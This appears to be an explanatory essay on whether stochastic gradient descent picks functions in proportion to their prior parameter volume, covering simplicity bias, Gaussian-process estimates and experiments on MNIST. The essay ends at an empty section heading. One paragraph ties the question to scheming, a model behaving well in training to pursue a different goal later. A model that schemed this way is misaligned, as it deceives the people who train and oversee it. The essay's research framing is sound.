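# Tests of whether stochastic gradient descent samples functions in proportion to their prior volume

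## Functions, parameter volume and the question being tested

A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Its many adjustable constants are called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights, measures the error on a small batch of examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the last two steps. A network generalises when it also gives the right outputs for examples outside the training set.

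Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training data. Classical learning theory gives little reason to expect such a network to generalise, because a model flexible enough to fit anything can fit the training examples and be wrong everywhere else. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that networks do have this flexibility. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the random labels and about 10 percent on test images, which is chance level. When trained on the true labels, without any of the usual measures against overfitting, the same classifier got 85.75 percent of the test images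 right.

A network can also fit the true training labels and still generalise badly. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n inputs with d coordinates each. A large enough network therefore has some setting of the weights that labels every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. Almost all possible labellings of a large test set have close to chance accuracy. For 100 test images in two classes, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, count 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible labellings. Over half of them get between 47 and 53 images wrong, and only about 10^-23 percent get three or fewer wrong. The networks they trained with SGD on handwritten digits got fewer than two wrong on average.

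One candidate explanation is a bias in SGD itself. A linear model with more weights than examples has infinitely many perfect fits, and SGD started from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm, meaning the one closest to zero. Zhang and colleagues derived this result but argued that a small norm explains little about why models generalize, because a preprocessing step on handwritten digits raised the solution's norm from about 220 to 390 while halving the test error.

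The other possible explanation for generalisation is the structure of the network. If most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise, then any method that finds such settings without a strong bias towards particular ones will usually find one that generalises. Chiang and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as the volume hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile two later tests of it that had opposite results.

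### From weights to functions

Testing any of this requires a clean distinction between a network's weights and the function that those weights compute. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the link between the two the parameter-function map. Write θ for a full list of weights, Θ for the set of all such lists and F for the set of functions that the network can express. The map is then

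$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to F, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta .$$

Many different θ give the same f. In many networks, for instance, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the outputs unchanged.

Whether two networks count as the same function depends on which inputs are considered. Alex Flint's post *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* uses black-and-white images of two by two pixels. There are 16 such images and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to assign each a 0 or a 1, and every network with four inputs and one binary output computes one of these functions. There are far too many possible real images to define functions this way, so Mingard and colleagues fix a training set and a small test set and ignore every other input. Among networks that fit the training set perfectly, a function is then defined by its labels for the test images. This definition is coarse,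 because two such networks that agree on 100 test images count as the same function even if they disagree on every input outside the two sets.

The prior volume of f is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute it:

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f]\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

Here P_par is the chosen distribution over weights, usually a Gaussian like the one used to initialize training, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the network with weights θ computes f and 0 otherwise.

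Now bring in a training set S. The Bayesian posterior is the probability of f among randomly drawn networks that fit S perfectly:

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)} .$$

The factor P(S|f) is 1 if f gets every training label right and 0 if it gets any wrong. P(S) is the total prior volume of all the functions that fit the training data. Since P(S) is the same for every f, the ratio between the probabilities of two fitting functions is the same in the posterior as in the prior. If one has a thousand times the prior volume of the other, it is a thousand times as likely in the posterior. A direct but very slow way to sample from the posterior is to guess and check, repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that fit.

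The optimiser probability is the fraction of training runs, from random starts, that end at f:

$$P_{\text{SGD}}(f|S) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[\Pr(f_{\theta_T} = f \mid \theta_0, S)\big] .$$

Here θ_0 stands for the starting weights and θ_T for the final ones. The probability inside the brackets covers the random choice of batches during training, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over starting weights drawn from the initial distribution. Mingard and colleagues normally stop a run after the first full pass through the data at which the network makes no training errors, and they discard runs that never reach that point. P_B measures the set of weights that compute f, while P_SGD measures the set of starting points from which training arrives at f, its basin of attraction. The definitions don't require the two to agree, so the experiments test whether they do. If they differ widely, SGD adds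 an important bias of its own, but if they agree across many architectures and datasets, most of the bias was there before training began.

Guess and check is infeasible for thousands of training images, so experimenters often replace the random network with its infinite-width limit, which is easier to compute with. Each output of a network with random weights is a sum of contributions from the units in the last hidden layer, each multiplied by its own independent random weight. The variance of those weights is scaled down as the layer widens so that the sum stays finite. By the central limit theorem, the sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of units grows. The outputs at several inputs approach a joint Gaussian in the same way, and a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is, by definition, a Gaussian process. Radford Neal showed this in 1994 for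 one hidden layer. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deep networks by widening the layers one after another, so that each layer receives Gaussian inputs from the one below. The covariance between the outputs at inputs x and x′ then follows a recursion from layer to layer, $K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(z(x))\,\phi(z(x'))]$, where z is a draw from the Gaussian process of the layer below, φ is the network's nonlinearity, and σ_w² and σ_b² set the spread of the weights and of the constant terms. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proved the result with all hidden layers widening together and for quite general weight distributions. This case is harder because units in a layer share the randomness of the layers below, but that randomness enters only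 through an average over the whole layer, which settles to a fixed value as the layer widens. The limit is called the neural network Gaussian process, and when the outputs are real numbers, conditioning it on training data takes only linear algebra. Real networks have finite width and classification needs further approximations, so a posterior computed this way is an estimate of P_B.

### A network with two weights

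A single unit with two weights and no constant term can show how P_B and P_SGD can differ. The unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise, and its weights are drawn from independent standard Gaussians. The training set is the one point (1,0) with label 1, and the test points are (0,1) and (1,1).

The sum inside the unit is w₁ at the training point, w₂ at (0,1) and w₁ + w₂ at (1,1), so the signs of these three sums determine which function the unit computes. Because w₁ and w₂ are independent standard Gaussians, the point (w₁, w₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The probability of each function is therefore the angle covered by the weights that produce it, divided by 360 degrees.

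Fitting the training point requires w₁ > 0. That is half the plane, so P(S) = 1/2. Within this half:

- If w₂ > 0, both test sums are positive and the test labels are 11. The region spans 90 degrees, a prior volume of 1/4.
- If w₂ lies between −w₁ and 0, the labels are 01. The region spans 45 degrees, or 1/8.
- If w₂ < −w₁, the labels are 00. This region also spans 45 degrees, or 1/8.

The labels 10 would require w₂ > 0 and w₁ + w₂ < 0, which is impossible when w₁ is positive. Dividing each prior volume by P(S) gives posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

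Suppose gradient descent trains the unit in tiny steps and stops at the first fit. A hard threshold has no useful slope, so training lowers a smooth loss on the sum inside the unit. As Zhang and colleagues note for linear models, each step changes the weights by a multiple of the input. The only input is (1,0), so every step moves w₁ and leaves w₂ unchanged.

Half of all runs start with w₁ > 0. These runs already fit the data, so they need no training, and their labels occur in the posterior proportions. The other half start with w₁ < 0. Gradient descent increases w₁ and stops as soon as it crosses zero, so w₁ ends barely positive. If w₂ is positive, which happens half the time, the labels are 11. If w₂ is negative, w₁ + w₂ is almost always negative too, because w₁ is so small, and the labels are 00. The labels are 01 only if w₂ falls between −w₁ and 0, an interval that shrinks towards nothing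 as the step size decreases.

| Test labels | Posterior | From starts with w₁ > 0 | From starts with w₁ < 0 | Gradient descent, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 00 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The functions 01 and 00 have equal volume, but gradient descent reaches 00 three times as often because 00's basin of attraction includes the whole quarter of the plane where both weights start out negative. Comparing probabilities function by function is a more demanding test than comparing average accuracy, which would differ only slightly here. If the true test labels were 11, a network drawn from the posterior would make 0.75 errors on average and one trained by gradient descent would make 0.875.

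### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of this work often conflate three claims: that random networks compute some functions much more often than others, that SGD has the same bias, and that the more common functions are simple.

Unequal volumes come from the architecture and the weight distribution, so one can check for them without training. A commenter on Flint's post calculated them by hand for a single unit with two binary inputs and a constant term, with all three parameters drawn uniformly from a cube. The function that always outputs 1 had probability 13/48, OR had 2/48 and AND had 1/48. In larger networks the differences span many orders of magnitude.

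Sampling random networks cannot establish that SGD follows volume, because that is a claim about training. To derive their guarantees on generalisation, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume an informal version of it, that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. The two-weight unit violates this assumption even though its volumes are unequal. How much a violation matters depends on how strong a version of the claim one wants. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) describe a strong version, in which training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, and say that it is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that the total probability of reaching each separate low-loss region follows the prior, regardless of how training samples within that region.

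The relationship between volume and simplicity depends on how simplicity is measured. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can compute this in general, so experiments use stand-ins, such as how well a standard compression method shortens the function's table of outputs. These stand-ins are not interchangeable with Kolmogorov complexity. A one-line program can compute whether an image has an even number of black pixels, but a single threshold unit can't do so at any setting of its weights, so the function has no volume in that unit's parameter space. For a similar reason, another commenter on Flint's post objected to the slogan that functions of low Kolmogorov complexity fill more space, though he accepted that "simple" functions do if "simple" means compressible in certain specific ways. Valle Pérez and colleagues connect volume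 to complexity through an upper bound from algorithmic information theory. Even given this bound, simple functions generalise well only if the function to be learned is simple, and the same group found that test error rose with the complexity of the function their network had to learn.

This question matters to people who study scheming, in which a model behaves well in training as a strategy for pursuing a different goal later. Some of their arguments start from the number of goals a schemer could have. In Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), for example, a schemer could have any of a very wide variety of goals. Whether that variety makes training likely to produce a schemer depends on how training selects among functions that do equally well on its data. Selection by volume is one of the few proposals that anyone has measured.

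### What "volume" refers to

The volume of a function f is P(f), the probability that weights drawn from the initial distribution compute f. It covers all weight settings that compute f, wherever they lie in parameter space. This definition makes more sense than geometric volume, which is often infinite because one can rescale weights without limit and keep the same function.

Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis differently. Their version holds that, among all the weights with zero training error, those with low test error take up a large share of the space. This groups many functions together, which can change the answer. Suppose that, on 100 test images, the one function with no errors is twenty times likelier than any function with a single error. There are 100 single-error functions, so together they are five times likelier than the perfect one, and a typical random fit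 makes a mistake even though the most probable function makes none. This volume also depends on the test set, since the same weights may generalise well to one set of inputs and badly to another. Pakman and colleagues call volume, as a fundamental explanation, "either tautological or ill-defined", and prefer to treat it as a consequence of simplicity bias. That seems right for volume as an explanation, but as a measurement it is well defined once the test set is fixed.

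Local volume is defined for a single trained network. Scherlis and Belrose measure how far they can move in straight lines from the network's weights before its behaviour changes by more than a set amount. The local volume is the prior probability of the region inside that boundary. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate this probability at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) uses a looser boundary, usually the point at which the training loss rises above 0.1, so networks inside one region may differ a good deal on test data.

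Local volume can be tiny while the volume of the function is large, because a function usually occupies many regions of parameter space. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, for example, gives a different point in that space but the same outputs. On two tasks, a spiral-shaped classification problem and modular arithmetic, Fan and colleagues measured smaller regions around the networks that training found than around others that fitted the same data and generalised better. They point out that the volume hypothesis could still hold if the networks that training finds belong to a class with many small regions, whose total volume is larger.

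## Why simple functions take up more parameter space

The argument that functions with large volume are simple starts with random computer programs. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it bits from coin flips. Any particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2^−l. The shortest program that prints an output x has K(x) bits, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity, so the computer prints x with probability at least 2^−K(x). Ray Solomonoff studied these probabilities in the 1960s. In 1974 Leonid Levin proved that the longer programs for x raise the total by no more than a constant factor, which gives the coding theorem:

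$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x)+O(1)} .$$

The term O(1) is a constant that does not depend on x.

A neural network of fixed size is not a universal computer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, worked out how much of the theorem holds for ordinary maps with a finite set of inputs. Given the map, a short program can run it on every input, count how often each output occurs, and build a code that gives frequent outputs short codewords. In a standard code of this kind, an output x with probability P(x) has a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so an output produced by one input in 1,024 needs about 10 bits. The codeword and the program together describe x, so the complexity of x, given the map, can't be much more than −log₂ P(x). This sets an upper limit on P(x), which is lower for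 more complex outputs.

The lower limit does not carry over to ordinary maps. It holds on a universal computer because the shortest program for x is one of the possible inputs. The inputs of an ordinary map are not arbitrary programs, and perhaps few or none of them produce a given simple output.

For a neural network, the random input is the list of weights and the output is the function f. The working form of the bound is then

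$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b} .$$

P(f) is the prior volume, and K̃(f) is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a > 0 and b depend on the network and the choice of estimate but not on f. Dingle and colleagues, who write b with the opposite sign, estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the largest value of K̃, and set b to zero by default. If a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. If b is also 0, the bound is about one in a million for a 20-bit function and one in a billion for a 30-bit function.

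Dingle and colleagues place five conditions on the map. It must be nonlinear and have many outputs. It must also have far more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can get a larger share of the inputs than others. It must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which appear complex when measured by compression. Finally, the map must be simple, with a description much shorter than that of a typical output.

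The bias towards simple outputs depends heavily on the last condition. For example, Dingle and colleagues built a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s, multiplied random binary vectors by it, and replaced each entry of the result with 0 or 1 according to its sign. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, so this map is strongly biased. But an output's probability did not correlate with its complexity, because the details of the matrix determined which outputs were common. When they instead generated each matrix by repeatedly shifting a single row, a bias towards simple outputs appeared only if that row was simple.

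Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet this condition. With n binary inputs, describing the map takes only instructions for loading the weights into the architecture and evaluating it on every input. The length of these instructions grows roughly as the logarithm of n, whereas a typical function takes 2^n bits to write down. The condition is harder to meet when the inputs are photographs, because the description of the map must include them, and a thousand photographs take far more bits to describe than a thousand labels. The derivation then limits only the complexity of the labels given the photographs.

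### Counting the functions of a small network

To test whether networks behave this way, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly in a random sample. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs (units that pass positive sums through unchanged and turn negative sums into zero) and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. The group drew between 10^7 and 10^10 random weight settings from several Gaussian and uniform distributions and counted how often each function occurred.

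The counts were extremely uneven, and the choice of weight distribution made little difference. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed 1/(r ln N), with N = 2^128 and no fitted parameters. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1 percent, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since a sample of 10^10 networks is too small to estimate probabilities much below 10^-10.

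To estimate complexity, they listed the function's 128 outputs in numerical order of the inputs and applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and splits it into "words", starting a new one whenever the next stretch is not a copy of something earlier. The Lempel-Ziv complexity is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A constant string has complexity 7 by definition. The function that copies the last input bit has outputs 010101…, which split into three words (0, then 1, then a long repetition), so its complexity is 21. In a sample of 10^8 networks, every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The pattern also held for the size of the smallest logical formula found for the function and for two measures of how easily a change in the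 input flips the output.

One of those two measures, the critical sample ratio, also works for images. It is the fraction of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. A close neighbour differs in one bit for binary inputs and lies within a chosen distance for images. A function with a low ratio has few boundaries between classes near the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 random weight settings for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded the labels each gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They could not estimate the probability of each labelling by counting repeats, so they used a Gaussian process. Labellings with a lower critical sample ratio were more probable.

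### A proof of bias in a single unit

The bound limits the form a bias can take but doesn't explain why networks have one. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) gives a direct proof for a very small network, a perceptron made of a single threshold unit with n binary inputs and no constant term. Let t be the number of the 2^n possible inputs that the unit labels 1. If the distribution of the weights stays the same when any weight changes sign, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n.

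The proof draws the weights in two steps, sizes first and signs second. Once the sizes are fixed, all 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely, and each pattern gives a different t. With two inputs and w₁ larger in size than w₂, the four cases are these:

| Sign of w₁ | Sign of w₂ | Inputs labelled 1 | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| + | − | 10, 11 | 2 |
| − | + | 01 | 1 |
| − | − | none | 0 |

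A uniform distribution over t gives functions very unequal probabilities, because few functions have an extreme t and many have a middling one. Only one function has t = 0, and the perceptron can compute only n functions with t = 1. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has probability 1/128, and each function with t = 1 has probability 1/896 on average. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-39.

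This is a bias towards low entropy, meaning functions that give nearly all inputs the same label. Such functions are simple in at least one sense, since a formula for them need only list the exceptions. Mingard and colleagues prove that fewer than 2n connectives per exception are enough. But entropy is a crude measure of complexity. The function that copies one input bit is very simple, yet it has the highest possible entropy because it labels exactly half of the inputs 1. Among the functions with t = 64, the seven that copy a single bit were the most common in the group's samples, so there is a further bias that the theorem doesn't cover. This further bias was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones.

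The same paper extends the result to deep networks. In the infinite-width limit, adding a ReLU layer to a network without constant terms never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. With very many layers, the two constant functions take up nearly all the volume. The paper reports only one exception to the low-entropy bias, a perceptron without a constant term whose inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Whenever it labels an input 1, it labels the opposite input 0, so t is always half the number of inputs. Adding layers or a constant term restores the low-entropy bias.

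### From volume to simplicity, but not back

If a = 1 and b = 0, a function with a volume of 2^−20 has an estimated complexity of at most 20 bits. But a function with an estimated complexity of 20 bits may have a volume of 2^−20, 2^−200, or zero if the network can't express it. A large volume therefore implies low complexity, while low complexity only sets a high upper limit on volume.

The bound is compatible even with no bias. If each of N functions had probability 1/N, none would exceed the bound, because it is about 1/N for the most complex functions and higher for all the others. Mingard and colleagues accept this in their 2020 paper and claim only that if the map is biased, the bias will follow the bound.

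Complexity sets only an upper bound on a function's probability. This is easy to miss in a plot of probability against complexity, because a sample of random networks contains only the functions that random weights produce, and these lie fairly close to the bound. Dingle and colleagues expect the bound to be tight for most inputs but weak for many outputs. For a network, this means that most weight settings compute functions near the bound, while many individual functions lie far below it. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats the presence of many simple outputs with low probability as a signature of simplicity bias.

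*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) partly explains which simple outputs are rare. In several maps, it found that the further an output's probability fell below the upper bound for its complexity, the simpler the inputs that produced it. Most inputs are complex, so the total probability of all these outputs is limited. If networks follow the same pattern, a simple function with small volume needs an unusually regular arrangement of weights. A randomly chosen network therefore probably computes a simple function of large volume, but we can't infer the volume of a particular simple function or goal from its simplicity. Guaranteeing that the volume is large requires other arguments, such as proofs that a larger network contains many copies of any function that a small one can compute.

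Any probability distribution defines a code in which likelier things have shorter descriptions. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that simplicity is therefore relative to a choice of code, just as high probability is relative to a choice of distribution. Even the random matrix above is biased towards outputs that are simple in the code built from its own probabilities. The finding that networks favour simple functions is informative only because the researchers used complexity measures that were not derived from the networks' own probabilities, so the networks could have failed to match them.

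Those measures are imperfect. Lempel-Ziv compression misses any regularity that isn't a repetition, and its value depends on the order of the inputs, though Valle Pérez and colleagues found the effect negligible for simple orderings. They also found that their network generalised better than chance on some functions with the maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity, though not on truly random ones, and suggest that its bias tracks a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel-Ziv. True Kolmogorov complexity wouldn't solve the problem for strings this short. It depends on the choice of universal computer up to a constant, and Sterkenburg notes that for any given string, two choices can differ by an arbitrarily large amount. A constant that hardly matters for a string of a billion bits can exceed the whole complexity of a 128-bit string. Nobody has yet explained why the bound works as well as it does on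 small systems.

### Activation functions and the chaotic regime

The bound depends on the architecture only through a and b, so it is of little use for comparing how strongly different networks are biased. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured this bias directly. They drew random weights for many architectures with two inputs and one output, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. They measured the picture's complexity by the average frequency of the waves that make it up, the average order of the polynomials that make it up, and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

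Nearly all random ReLU networks gave smooth, simple pictures, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. When the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) was a sine, a Gaussian or tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. The number of units per layer had no effect. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tended to make functions simpler in every architecture, while letting units multiply one another's outputs tended to make them more complex. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies, whose random functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it is practically useless. These measurements describe the complexity of a typical random network, while the Boolean counts concern the probability of individual functions.

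The group also tested GPT-2, an early language model, before training. They drew random weights 1,000 times, each time giving the model one random token (a word or piece of a word) and letting it generate 100 more by always choosing the most likely next token. The sequences were fairly repetitive on average. Switching the activation function to ReLU made them simpler, and switching to tanh or sine made them more complex, much as in the small networks. The test covers only text generated by this greedy method, which gives a narrow view of the function the model computes.

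Tanh networks are useful for experiments because their bias toward simple functions is adjustable. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying all the weights by ten only rescales the output, so the labels stay the same. In a tanh network, it pushes most units to the flat ends of the curve, where their outputs are close to −1 or 1. Once the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, is large enough, small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer, and similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime.

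In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias towards simple functions by changing σ_w while keeping the architecture fixed. Their network had seven binary inputs and ten tanh layers of 40 units, and they drew 10^8 random weight settings at each of several values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the probabilities resembled those of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, deep in the chaotic regime, the bias was weaker, but they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

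Even so, a random network at σ_w = 8 almost always computed a complex function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is nearly what Mingard and colleagues observed at σ_w = 1. If the bias is slightly weaker, complex functions take up most of the volume. Suppose the probability falls only as 2^−0.8K. A particular function of 50 bits is still 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely as a particular function of 100 bits. But there are 2^50 times as many functions of 100 bits, so a random network is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely to compute one of them as to compute a function of 50 bits.

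The group trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, using a variant of SGD that returns more often to the examples the network gets wrong, and tested them on the other 64. Over 1,000 random starts for each target, the σ_w = 8 networks did much worse than the σ_w = 1 networks on simple targets. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the function that the σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target.

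Larger initial weights also change where training begins, so this could be an effect of training rather than volume. But Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions without simulating training. They combined the share of random networks at each level of complexity with the chance that the best functions at that level fit the data. Their predictions captured the main trends for both values of σ_w.

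They found the same pattern on images, though the systems were too large for them to repeat the full prediction. In tanh networks with layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, test error rose with σ_w and with depth, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. Raising σ_w from 1 to 2 in a ten-layer network also made random labellings of the digits much more complex, as measured by the critical sample ratio.

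### When a bias towards simplicity helps

The bias toward simple functions has to be strong to offset the much larger number of functions that make test errors. In the experiment with 64 training and 64 test inputs, 2^64 functions fit the training labels, including the target. About 1.3 × 10^13 of them get exactly 13 test labels wrong, an error rate of 20 percent. For the target's prior volume to be comparable to this group's total, it must be trillions of times the group's average. This is possible for a simple target, because changing 13 of its labels at random nearly always gives a more complex function. It isn't possible for a complex target, since the changed functions are about as complex as the target itself.

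No bias improves a learner's accuracy when averaged over all possible targets. If every Boolean function were equally likely to be the target, the test labels would be random whatever the training labels were, and any learner would get half of them wrong on average. A bias that helps on simple targets must therefore hurt on others. Consistent with this, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that on random targets their network did no better than picking at random among all the functions that fit the training data, and sometimes did worse. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues (2025), the advantage of the σ_w = 1 networks shrank as the target became more complex. On handwritten digits, it shrank when they replaced 25 and then 50 percent of the training labels with wrong ones.

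The group also tested the effect of discarding every function above a chosen complexity limit. If the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. They did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of an unbiased learner grew steadily, but that of the σ_w = 1 network hardly changed because its prior already gave complex functions very little weight.

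The explanation of generalisation therefore needs a second premise, that the tasks people train networks on are simple in the relevant sense. Valle Pérez and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. They used Gaussian processes to estimate the total volume of networks that fit 10,000 training images, and the estimate fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones.

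A function that a short program can compute is not always simple for a neural network. Teney and colleagues trained networks to determine whether the sum of a list of integers from 0 to 15 leaves a remainder of at most M/2 when divided by M. A one-line program can do this for any M. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the answer flips more often as the sum grows, it fitted the training data perfectly but failed on the test data. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units solved all three versions after the researchers scaled up their internal signals, which shifts the bias towards complexity. Networks with other activation functions failed however much the researchers tuned them, so matching the bias to the complexity of the task isn't sufficient. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can have a similar problem. The literature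 review in *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work that used their extreme simplicity bias to construct data sets on which they fail to learn from noisy examples.

A strong simplicity bias can also lead to the wrong function when more than one fits the training data. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues trained networks to output a number that matched both a handwritten digit and the brightness of a coloured band beside it. Either cue was enough to do well in training, and networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour. Accuracy at reading the digit was highest at an intermediate setting and fell when the researchers pushed the bias further towards complexity.

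## Comparing SGD with a Gaussian process, function by function

To test whether SGD samples functions in proportion to their prior volume, experimenters need to compare how often repeated training produces each function with how often that function occurs among random networks that fit the training data.

Valle Pérez and colleagues first attempted this comparison in 2018 with their network of seven binary inputs. They picked a target function at random, trained the network many times on 118 of the 128 inputs, and counted how often training produced each function. They repeated this with other training sets and averaged the results. For the random networks, they calculated each function's probability from the corresponding Gaussian process. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter.

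Plain SGD never fit the training data in this task, so the group used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and the variant that returns more often to the examples the network gets wrong. The agreement also depended on the prior. It was good when σ_w and σ_b, which set the spread of the weights and constant terms, were both 10, and much worse when both were 1. A good match is weaker evidence if experimenters can choose the prior after seeing the results.

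### Counting functions over a million training runs

Mingard and colleagues moved the comparison to real data and plain SGD. They also based the prior on the distribution used to initialize the weights, which left them less freedom to adjust it. The only difference was that the bias terms had a small random spread in the prior but started at zero in training.

Their main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with even digits labelled 0 and odd digits labelled 1. They fixed a training set of 10,000 images and a test set of 100. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs each, or about 1.85 million weights. In each run, they trained the network from new starting weights, in batches of 32, until it first fit the training set perfectly. They then recorded its labels for the 100 test images as a string of 0s and 1s. They estimated P_SGD(f|S) as the share of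 runs that ended with a given string. Most of their experiments used between 10,000 and a million runs.

Counting works here only because the same strings recur across runs. If all 2^100 strings were equally likely, a million runs would almost certainly produce a million different strings, and nobody could estimate a probability from them.

### Two estimates of the posterior

The calculation of the posterior depends on the loss. With squared loss, the network treats the two labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and tries to output them. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs at the training and test images are jointly Gaussian before training, and conditioning on the training labels leaves the test outputs Gaussian, with mean and covariance

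$$\mu = K_{ES}\,(K_{SS} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \Sigma = K_{EE} - K_{ES}\,(K_{SS} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} K_{SE} .$$

S stands for the training images and E for the test images. The K matrices hold the prior covariances between outputs, I is the identity matrix, and y is the list of training labels. The variance σ² = 0.002 allows outputs to miss their targets by about 0.04. Mingard and colleagues drew sets of 100 test outputs from this distribution, converted positive outputs to 1 and the rest to 0, and counted the resulting strings as they had for SGD.

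This sampling is exact apart from the width limit, but its posterior differs slightly from the one guess and check would give. The sampling method requires training outputs close to −1 or 1, whereas guess and check requires only that they have the right sign. The rule for stopping SGD also depends only on signs. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats training and test labels differently, but believe the effect is small.

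The more common loss for classification is cross-entropy, which penalises a network more heavily the less probability it gives to the correct label. For this loss, they conditioned only on the signs of the outputs. The posterior is then no longer Gaussian, because learning an output's sign cuts off half of its bell curve. They approximated the posterior with expectation propagation, a standard method that replaces each cut-off with a Gaussian factor. The method adjusts these factors one at a time until the mean and variance at each training image match what the true cut-off would give.

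Expectation propagation can estimate the prior probability of any labelling of any set of images. It gives P(S) when applied to the training images, and P(f) when applied to the training and test images together. The ratio P(f)/P(S) is the posterior probability of f. This works even for functions much too rare to appear in a sample.

The drawback of expectation propagation is its inaccuracy. In 2018 the group thought its probability estimates were too high, but by 2020 they had concluded that the estimates were too low, especially for less likely functions. They corrected for this by multiplying all the probabilities in an experiment by a constant, so that the probabilities of the functions found by the optimiser added up to 1. For this network on MNIST, the constant was 3.59. The cross-entropy comparisons can therefore show whether the two lists rank functions similarly but provide little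 evidence about whether the probabilities are equal, while the squared-loss comparisons test both.

### The result on handwritten digits

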